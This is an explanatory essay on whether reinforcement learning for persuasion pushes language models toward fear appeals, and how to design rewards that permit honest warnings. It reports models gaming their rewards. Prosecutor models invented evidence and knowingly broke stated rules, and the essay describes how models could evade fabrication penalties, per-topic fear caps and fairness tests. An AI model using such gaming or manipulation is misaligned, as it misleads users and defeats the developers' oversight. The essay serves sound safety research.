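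Jiang and colleagues report no measure of emotional tone, so their results don't show whether the ads became more or less frightening. They do report that after enough training steps, the text became repetitive or irrelevant while the reward model's scores kept rising. They therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings. People asked to look for irrelevant text would not necessarily notice a gradual increase in warnings.

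A weak reward model might not learn much about fear, because an effect as small as the one in the headline experiments would rarely decide which ad in a pair got more clicks. But a reward model that is right 57% of the time makes many mistakes, and nobody knows whether those mistakes favour frightening ads.

Advertisers were a second filter, because AdLlama suggested new versions of an ad and the advertiser chose which ones to run. A bookshop that wrote a cheerful ad about spending the weekend reading could reject a gloomy rewrite. Advertisers evidently liked the suggestions, because they created 18.5% more ad versions with AdLlama than with the comparison model.

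The mix of products could also hide a rise in fear appeals. Only about 4% of the advertisers were in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotech, where warnings fit naturally, so even a large rise there would barely change the average across all ads. Meta could check for such a rise by giving both models the same original ads and coding their suggestions for fear, separately for each industry.

### Political emails and repeated testing

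Campaigns chose messages by their results long before language models could write them. *Bill wants to meet you* (2015), a WFSU public radio story, reports that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign tested 12 to 18 versions of nearly every email on part of its mailing list. In the British political experiments, a reward model, rather than real supporters, chose from a similar number of drafts (12).

*Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur and colleagues, 2023) describes American campaign emails eight years later, during the 2020 election cycle. It draws on more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations. The researchers measured how often senders used six tactics to get people to open an email. Three were outright deceptive, such as making a message look like part of an ongoing conversation, and the median active sender used them in 5% of emails. The other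 three, which included sensational clickbait, exploited curiosity or put pressure on people, and the median active sender used them in 37% of emails.

Mathur and colleagues also found that senders refined these tactics through A/B testing, sending different versions to different people and comparing the results. They found this by collecting emails in different parts of the United States.

The evidence doesn't show that testing produced the tactics. Campaigns could have copied them from each other, or hired consultants who already used them, and then tested only the details. A 37% share could have arisen in several ways. Choosing the best of 18 drafts would raise a tactic's share from 10% to 85% if drafts with it always beat drafts without it, but a tactic that started at 37% and gave no advantage would stay at 37%.

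The losing emails would help to show whether testing favours clickbait. It does if clickbait is much more common among the winners than among all the drafts. The effect can also grow with repeated testing, because a writer who sees a clickbait email win is likely to write the next dozen in the same style. Clickbait's share of the drafts then rises with each round, which makes repeated testing more like training than a single choice between drafts.

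None of the tactics described is a fear appeal, although pressure to open an email resembles false urgency. The emails support the broader worry that people who select messages by early results may end up keeping manipulative ones, but they don't show that those messages would include fear appeals.

### Signatures, donations and debts

In the political conversations described earlier, facts changed opinions more than other strategies did, which suggested that training would favor facts over fear appeals. That advantage disappears when the goal is to get people to act. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight strategies for persuading British adults to sign. Leading with facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.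 A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, at 21.2 points.

No strategy centered on fear. Of the two closest, one tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and the other asked people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing. Both got more signatures than facts about the issue did, but neither raised signing by more than 20.6 points.

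Fear appeals would therefore face a weaker rival if developers rewarded signatures instead of opinions. They still might not gain much, because the strategies differed so little. The full gap between the best and worst strategies was 7.5 points. If a tactic that starts at 10% of messages had that advantage over everything else, ideal training with β at 0.1 would raise it only to about 19%.

The two rewards also depend on different people. Conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but they raised signing mainly among those who did. A model rewarded for signatures would therefore learn mostly from supporters. Its reward would hardly fall if its warnings alienated everyone else, as the gloomy climate text may have done with doubters.

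AI's most impressive effect on real behaviour has been on donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with one or the other, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

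The researchers had told the AI to use one strategy, explaining concretely what a donation achieves, which would be the efficacy statement in a fear appeal. The result suggests that such a statement can be very effective without a threat to the donor, although the experiment didn't test whether adding a threat would have raised more. Some facts about a charity for children in danger are also frightening in themselves.

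About four and a half months later, the participants faced a new decision about donating, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect. A developer who based the reward on the first donation would therefore have learned nothing from it about the second.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) used a design that could be adapted to study fear. Participants read six charity posts, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people. They rated how persuasive each post was, and could like or dislike it and give the charity part of a ten-cent bonus. If some of the posts were frightening, a researcher could see whether the same post scored highest on all three measures.

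Frightening messages would come most naturally in debt collection, since a collector can warn of real consequences. But the research on AI collectors has relied heavily on simulation. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes its method as exploratory and simulated. *Everyone is unique* (2026) also simulates conversations, and uses human annotators to judge whether the collector is clear and empathetic, a standard that would probably discourage threats.

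The second of these papers includes a category of debtor behaviour called "false compliance", in which the debtor agrees to pay but does not intend to. Fear could easily produce this, because a frightened debtor may promise anything to end the conversation. A model rewarded for promises would then learn to frighten people, while a model rewarded for payments would get no reward for the same conversation.

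### Four rewards compared

This is roughly where the evidence stands for four rewards a developer might choose:

| Reward | Does the evidence favour fear? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Slightly against, though other negative wording helps | Good for headlines on one website, weak for full fear appeals |
| Single act | Yes for easy acts, unclear for effortful ones | Moderate |
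| Repeated behaviour | A little, but less than for a single act | Weak |
| Continued trust | Probably not | Very weak |

The best available data point slightly against the idea that rewarding clicks would favour fear, which is surprising because clicks come early and require no effort from the reader. A full fear appeal with a recommendation might still get more clicks than a headline that contains a few fear words.

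For single acts, the main evidence for using fear comes from the meta-analyses, in which fear appeals for one-time acts had about twice the effect of those for repeated ones. Effort may matter as much as how many times people have to act. In the climate experiment, the gloomy text seemed to have opposite effects on two single acts, agreeing to share a post and searching a page for numbers.

Repeated behaviour is harder to judge, because few of these studies followed people for long. The meta-analyses show a positive effect, but much of that evidence is about what people intended to do or said they had done. The message may also become less effective with repetition. Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks over time, possibly because readers had grown used to their style.

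Phone notifications show a similar pattern. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that clicks on notifications written from fixed templates typically fall by 15% to 25% over 30 days. One system that used a language model to vary the wording had 18% more engagement than templates after four weeks. These figures come second-hand from very different systems and aren't about fear in particular. But they suggest that a model rewarded over a month might learn to vary its warnings before it learned to give fewer of them.

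The evidence on trust is indirect. For example, people who suspected that a climate disaster image came from AI had lower trust. The larger risk is probably false alarms. If a health app warns someone about five harmless symptoms, she may book five appointments, and each would count as a success for a model rewarded for bookings. The harm comes later, when she ignores the sixth warning, and by then the model has already been rewarded for the first five.

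## Designing rewards that allow honest warnings

A developer who wants fewer false alarms would do better to penalize exaggerated and invented dangers than to penalize every mention of danger. A model trained with the broader penalty would also stop telling people that a faulty heater can poison them. The developer first has to define what separates a true warning from an exaggerated or invented one, and then score that difference in a way that a model can't easily get around.

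### When a warning becomes manipulation

Suppose a model tells someone, "Your heater's flue is cracked, so carbon monoxide could kill you in your sleep. Turn it off tonight and get an engineer to replace the flue." If the flue is cracked, this is a fair warning, because the danger is real, it justifies this much alarm, and the remedy works. If the heater is sound, the same words are a lie. The warning is harder to judge when the flue is slightly worn, especially if the message dwells on a family who died.

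In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide. They acknowledge that the two often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good research on exercise and also shames a client about his body.

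They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, and even rational persuasion can cause it. Process harm is damage to the person's ability to decide freely, and manipulation causes it even if the decision turns out well. A reward based only on outcomes doesn't account for process harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues sort a model's means of persuasion into six groups and rank them by their risk of process harm. The examples here are invented:

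| Mechanism | Risk | How it might appear in a warning about a heater |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | The model claims to be a gas engineer |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | It describes one death as a wave of deaths |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | It claims to be losing sleep over the user's safety |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | It praises the user as a careful parent, then recommends the costliest repair |
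| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | It quotes £3,000 for a new heater first, so that a £900 repair looks cheap |
| Personalisation | Lower | It points out that the user sleeps next to the heater |

Fearmongering belongs to the second group. El-Sayed and colleagues define it as exaggerating or inventing dangers, and they give two techniques: repeating a minor danger until it seems large, and treating isolated incidents as a trend. Both can work with true sentences, so a fact-checker who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

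The philosopher Robert Noggle's standard covers these cases. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A belief falls short if it is false. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something barely relevant, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't fit the situation. Someone who has just read ten true stories about carbon monoxide deaths may believe nothing false, yet be far more afraid than a slightly worn flue justifies.

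Noggle's standard allows provoking strong fear of a serious danger. The encyclopedia notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even if they tell people nothing new.

Some philosophers call influence manipulative if the influencer regards the resulting belief or emotion as faulty, while others require it to be faulty in fact. The second definition suits reward design better. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained often failed to identify their own inventions as false, so they might not count as manipulators under the first definition, even though the juror would be just as wrong about the case.

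An accurate message can also manipulate people by pressuring them rather than tricking them. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) points out that some clear cases of manipulation seem to work this way. A model could send a correct reminder about the flue every hour until the user gives in, and a reward that checks only accuracy would give it the highest score.

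### Accurate warnings to anxious people

Even a single accurate warning may exploit its reader. Suppose a model learns that a user takes his pulse ten times a day. It tells him, correctly, that an irregular heartbeat can lead to a stroke, because people like him tend to buy heart monitors when they hear this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation includes playing on a supposed weakness, which would cover this message even though it is true. El-Sayed and colleagues raise the same worry about models that pick out highly neurotic people and send them frightening messages.

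This is a strong objection to rewarding accuracy alone. But anxious people have strokes too, so it would be a mistake to stop warning them. El-Sayed and colleagues don't object to personalisation as such. For example, they count giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work as rational persuasion.

The reward should let a model give a more alarming warning when a person's risk is higher, but not when the person is easier to frighten. A developer could test this with pairs of simulated users who have the same age, health and question, but one writes calmly and the other anxiously. The developer could lower the reward if the model gives the anxious user a more alarming warning, but not if it gives that user a calmer explanation. The model might get around the test by writing the same warning for both users but sending it to the anxious one more often or late at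 night, so the comparison should include timing and frequency.

### What the law and developers' rules forbid

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, and the main ban applies only if all of them hold:

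1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the guidelines extend it to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for example because those techniques earned good ratings in reinforcement learning. A developer whose model drifted toward false alarms therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody had asked for them. The guidelines exempt merely incidental manipulation, provided the developer took appropriate precautions.

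The last condition excludes much more. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the risk of burglary and talks a million households into paying £5 a month for an alarm they don't need. No household loses much, so it would be hard to show significant harm to any one of them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines in principle exclude from the ban systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues chose to study harms below this threshold, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

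The alarm seller could still be breaking consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

A second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. One of the guidelines' examples is a chatbot that detects disadvantaged people's susceptibility to "fear-based narratives" and incites them to violence. This ban also requires significant harm. Ordinary anxiety is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, though under the guidelines the main ban may cover manipulation that exploits other weaknesses. The law has since changed. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a new prohibition due to take effect on 2 December 2026, but it concerns AI systems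 that generate or alter realistic images and video.

Honest warnings remain legal. The European Commission says lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as the system explains its objectives and gives people relevant and accurate information.

Developers' own rules against manipulation apply even without significant harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. It also tells Claude not to manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, threats or the exploitation of emotions, even if the business deploying it asks for this. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation. Both documents would allow an accurate warning about a cracked flue, but the burglary chatbot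 would break at least Anthropic's rules.

Written rules can lose to a reward, however, as Wei and colleagues found when they tried to correct their prosecutors.

### Penalties for bad tactics

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the models what was allowed. A longer prompt defined every permitted and forbidden strategy. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 clean games, meaning games in which the judge had found no forbidden strategy. Either the model itself or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had written these games. Finally, they added a penalty to the reward:

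r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 m

Here m is the number of different misaligned strategies that the judge found in the game, and the rest is the original reward for shifting the juror's belief and keeping to the format. The number of misaligned strategies per game fell by these amounts:

| Remedy | When measured | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 14% |
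| Rules and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 19% | 27% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 45% | 16% |
| Rules and penalty | After 200 steps | 57% | 55% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's games and penalty | After 200 steps | 72% | 61% |

Without the penalty, the improvements in the first three rows wore off, and the models quickly went back to the forbidden strategies once they trained on belief change. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's games still used fewer of these strategies than models that hadn't, at the same point in training. Some models wrote in their reasoning which strategies the rules prohibited and then used them anyway.

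The penalty also reduced persuasion. With the rules and the penalty, the average shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with 76% and 132% when Wei and colleagues rewarded belief change alone. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's games raised the gains to 31% and 49%. Part of the reduction was desirable, because some of the lost persuasion had relied on invented confessions.

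A fixed penalty doesn't deter a tactic that raises the reward by more than the penalty. Suppose the juror is at 45%, an honest argument would raise that to 55%, and an invented confession would raise it to 90%. The confession earns 0.35 more than the honest argument before a penalty of 0.30, so it still scores 0.05 higher. The judge also counts each strategy only once per game, so further inventions add no penalty.

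The penalty worked better against coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distortive ones, such as inventing or twisting evidence. It would probably work less well against inflated warnings too, because exaggerating a danger is a distortion. This may be because a model can easily stop writing "you must be 98% sure" but often can't detect that it has made something up.

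When Wei and colleagues trained models to spot their own fabrications, the models became nearly perfect at it but used misaligned strategies almost as often as before. Training with the penalty instead reduced misaligned strategies but did not significantly improve the models' ability to spot fabrications. A developer could try combining the two.

The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the strategies at the end. The prosecutors may partly have learned to write misconduct that this judge overlooks, in which case the true reduction is smaller than measured. The human check is somewhat reassuring, because it included games from models halfway through training with the penalty, and the reviewers mostly agreed with the judge.

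For fear appeals, the bigger problem is the longer prompt's list of permitted strategies, which includes negative emotion, scarcity and time pressure. This expressly allowed the model to use fear, and most fear appeals would carry no penalty. An exaggerated one might count as misrepresentation or false information, but only if it distorted an item of evidence or invented a specific, checkable fact. The judge was told not to count unjustified conclusions as false claims. That rule makes sense for a prosecutor's closing argument, but in a sales chat it would leave "this could destroy your family" unpenalized.

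El-Sayed and colleagues instead list this tactic, the stimulation of negative emotions, as manipulative. Penalizing every use of it would punish the fair warning about the cracked flue, but permitting every use would leave the burglary chatbot unpenalized, so a good reward has to depend on what the warning claims.

### Scoring an honest and an inflated warning

Suppose 1 in 200 people who hike in an invented valley this summer will catch an infection from a tick unless they use repellent, which halves the risk. A model writes three versions of a warning. They all end by saying what repellent does and that the kiosk in the car park sells it, but they start differently:

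| Version | First sentence | Readers who use repellent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "About 1 in 200 people who hike here this summer will catch an infection from a tick." | 30% |
| Inflated | "About 1 in 20 people who hike here this summer will catch an infection from a tick." | 38% |
| Vague | "One tick bite here could put you in intensive care." | 36% |

An outcome-only reward would be 0.30, 0.38 and 0.36, so the honest version comes last. To reward accuracy as well, the developer could subtract

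0.2 × |log₁₀(stated risk / true risk)|

The inflated version states ten times the true risk, and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so it loses 0.2 and ends up with 0.18, while the honest version keeps its 0.30. The penalty uses the absolute value of the logarithm, so a message that states a tenth of the true risk also loses 0.2. False reassurance can kill people too, and without the absolute value the model could avoid the penalty by understating every danger.

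The vague version loses no points because it states no figure. It now scores highest, so a model would soon learn to leave out the numbers.

The developer could instead ask readers how many of the next 1,000 hikers they expect to catch an infection this summer, and put the typical answer into the formula in place of the stated risk. Suppose readers of the first two versions believe what they read, while readers of the vague one guess 1 in 10. That is 20 times the true risk, so the vague version loses 0.26 and falls to 0.10. If each version starts as a third of the model's drafts and β is 0.1, ideal training leads to these shares:

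| Reward | Honest | Inflated | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| Outcome minus error in the stated risk | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| Outcome minus error in readers' beliefs | 70% | 21% | 9% |

Asking readers also guards against claims that are accurate but misleading. Someone who hikes in the valley for ten summers without repellent has about a 5% chance, or 1 in 20, of catching an infection at some point (1 − 0.995¹⁰). The model could write "1 in 20 regular hikers catches an infection" and pass a fact-check, but most readers would think it meant this year.

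Surveying readers about what they concluded from a message costs money, and a developer who replaces them with a language model has to trust its guesses about their answers. When the true risk is uncertain, a fair rule would accept any figure within the range that experts consider plausible, but a model rewarded for getting people to act would probably learn to quote the top of that range every time.

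The score doesn't measure how afraid people are either. A hiker may know that the risk is 1 in 200 and still lie awake over it. No survey can show the right amount of worry, but readers could say whether ticks worry them more than the drive to the valley. If the drive is more dangerous but the warning makes readers worry more about ticks, Noggle would have grounds to call the emotion faulty.

### Requiring a remedy

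A warning that doesn't tell people how to avoid the danger can leave them frightened and helpless, so they stop listening. A developer could prevent this by giving full reward only to messages that recommend an action and say accurately that it works. The experiments on people suggest that this would also make warnings more persuasive.

The model can cheat most easily by overselling the remedy. "Repellent stops every tick" passes a crude check for an efficacy statement, but it is what El-Sayed and colleagues call an unsubstantiated guarantee. The model could also recommend a useless product that is on sale. The developer should therefore score the claimed benefit the same way as the claimed danger, by comparing what readers believe about repellent with what it does.

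The reward should give calm messages as much credit as frightening ones for offering a good remedy. If only frightening messages could earn that credit, training would encourage the model to add warnings of danger to ordinary advice.

For some problems, an honest warning can't include a good remedy. A doctor may have to tell a patient that their disease will get worse whatever they do. A model that had to end every warning with a solution would either avoid such subjects or make something up. The reward should not penalize a model for saying that nothing is known to help.

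### Counting resistance and regret

Much resistance goes unrecorded because people leave, or comply and resent it. The developer can easily account for people who leave by counting everyone who started the conversation and giving the model no reward for those who left without changing their minds. To detect resentment among those who complied, the developer could ask them a few weeks later whether they felt pressured and whether they are glad they acted.

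Regret is an especially poor measure for fear appeals. If a chatbot scares someone into buying a burglar alarm, she probably won't be burgled, and she may thank the chatbot for it. She probably wouldn't have been burgled without the alarm either, but she can't observe what would have happened. A false warning will therefore leave more customers satisfied when the danger is less likely.

A better question would be whether buyers would buy the alarm again after the developer tells them that about 1 home in 500 on their street is burgled each year. This is close to how the European Commission describes manipulation, as leading people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of the influences on them. The model can't easily use flattery to change the answer, because someone else provides the figures.

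Telling people how the model tried to influence them is a harsher test. Doing so roughly halved the effect of the British chatbot described earlier, even though the chatbot argued with facts and evidence. The chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which may explain part of the loss, but a reward based on disclosure could still penalize honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

Any reward based on buyers' feelings also encourages the model to manage those feelings. For example, it could learn to follow each sale with a message congratulating the buyer on protecting her family. Survey results may also be biased, because the buyers who felt worst treated may be the least willing to reply.

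### Waiting for the result

A delayed reward addresses false alarms and empty promises. Instead of counting appointments, a health app could check weeks later whether each one was worthwhile. Suppose a needless appointment costs the model 1 point and a serious illness that it failed to warn about costs 50. For a symptom that has probability p of being serious, warning is better if

50p > 1 − p

which means p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The app would recommend an appointment for a symptom with a 5% chance of being serious and offer reassurance about one with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The ratio of 50 to 1 is a moral judgement about how much inconvenience an early diagnosis is worth, and a developer who used this reward would have to choose it openly.

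Gaps in the records could train the model to warn too rarely. Someone who gets reassurance instead of a warning may later fall ill and go straight to a hospital that never informs the app. The reward would then penalize the model for needless appointments but not for missed illnesses. To prevent this, the developer would have to follow up a random sample of the people who got no warning.

A reward for lasting behaviour has a different weakness, because one way to keep people taking a medicine for a year is to keep them scared for a year. The European Commission's guidelines point out that psychological harm can build up over time before anyone notices it. So a developer who rewards long-term compliance should also measure long-term anxiety, and compare it with that of people who were given the same advice calmly.

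Waiting for final results also makes training harder, because a year-long trial produces few of them and most of the differences between them will have nothing to do with a message's wording. Developers will be tempted to train a reward model that predicts the final result from early signals. If those signals are clicks and bookings, the reward will again favour messages that get them.

### Capping fear at its starting level

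The last design targets drift directly. The developer measures the share of the starting model's responses that use fear appeals on a fixed set of prompts, then penalizes the trained model for exceeding it. This works even if the developer doesn't know which flaw in the reward is making fear appeals more common.

However, capping fear appeals at their starting share does not distinguish exaggeration from honest warnings. Suppose fear appeals start at 10% of messages and earn 0.2 more reward than anything else. To hold them at 10%, the developer has to subtract 0.2 from the reward for each one, which cancels their whole advantage. This does no harm if the advantage came from exaggeration, but if it came from telling people about real dangers, the cap stops the model from learning to do so more often. There is also no special reason to preserve the starting share, since the original model may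 have picked up its habits from campaigns whose funders simply liked threatening messages.

A single cap across all topics would also be easy to get around. The model could use fear in 20% of its messages about insurance, where fear raises its reward, and in none about smoke alarms, where people need it. If the two topics were equally common, the average would still be 10%. Separate caps for each topic would prevent this, but the model could still write fewer warnings and make each one more graphic, turn to guilt, or tell stories that the coder doesn't recognize as fear appeals. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict how much people change, so a model that stayed under the cap might influence people just as strongly.

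The share of messages that contained warnings before training is more useful as a baseline for deciding when to review the model's messages than as a limit. With 1,000 messages from before training and 1,000 from after, a rise from 10% to 13% is larger than chance would usually produce. People could then read a sample of the new warnings and check whether the dangers are real. If they are, the model may have improved.

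A model can learn to exploit any measure included in its reward, so a developer should keep at least one out. The question about buying again after hearing the true risk would be a good choice, since it is already too slow and expensive for everyday training. El-Sayed and colleagues also recommend red teaming, in which testers repeatedly try to get a model to fearmonger. A tester could pose as a parent worried about a harmless rash and count the messages before the model mentions meningitis.
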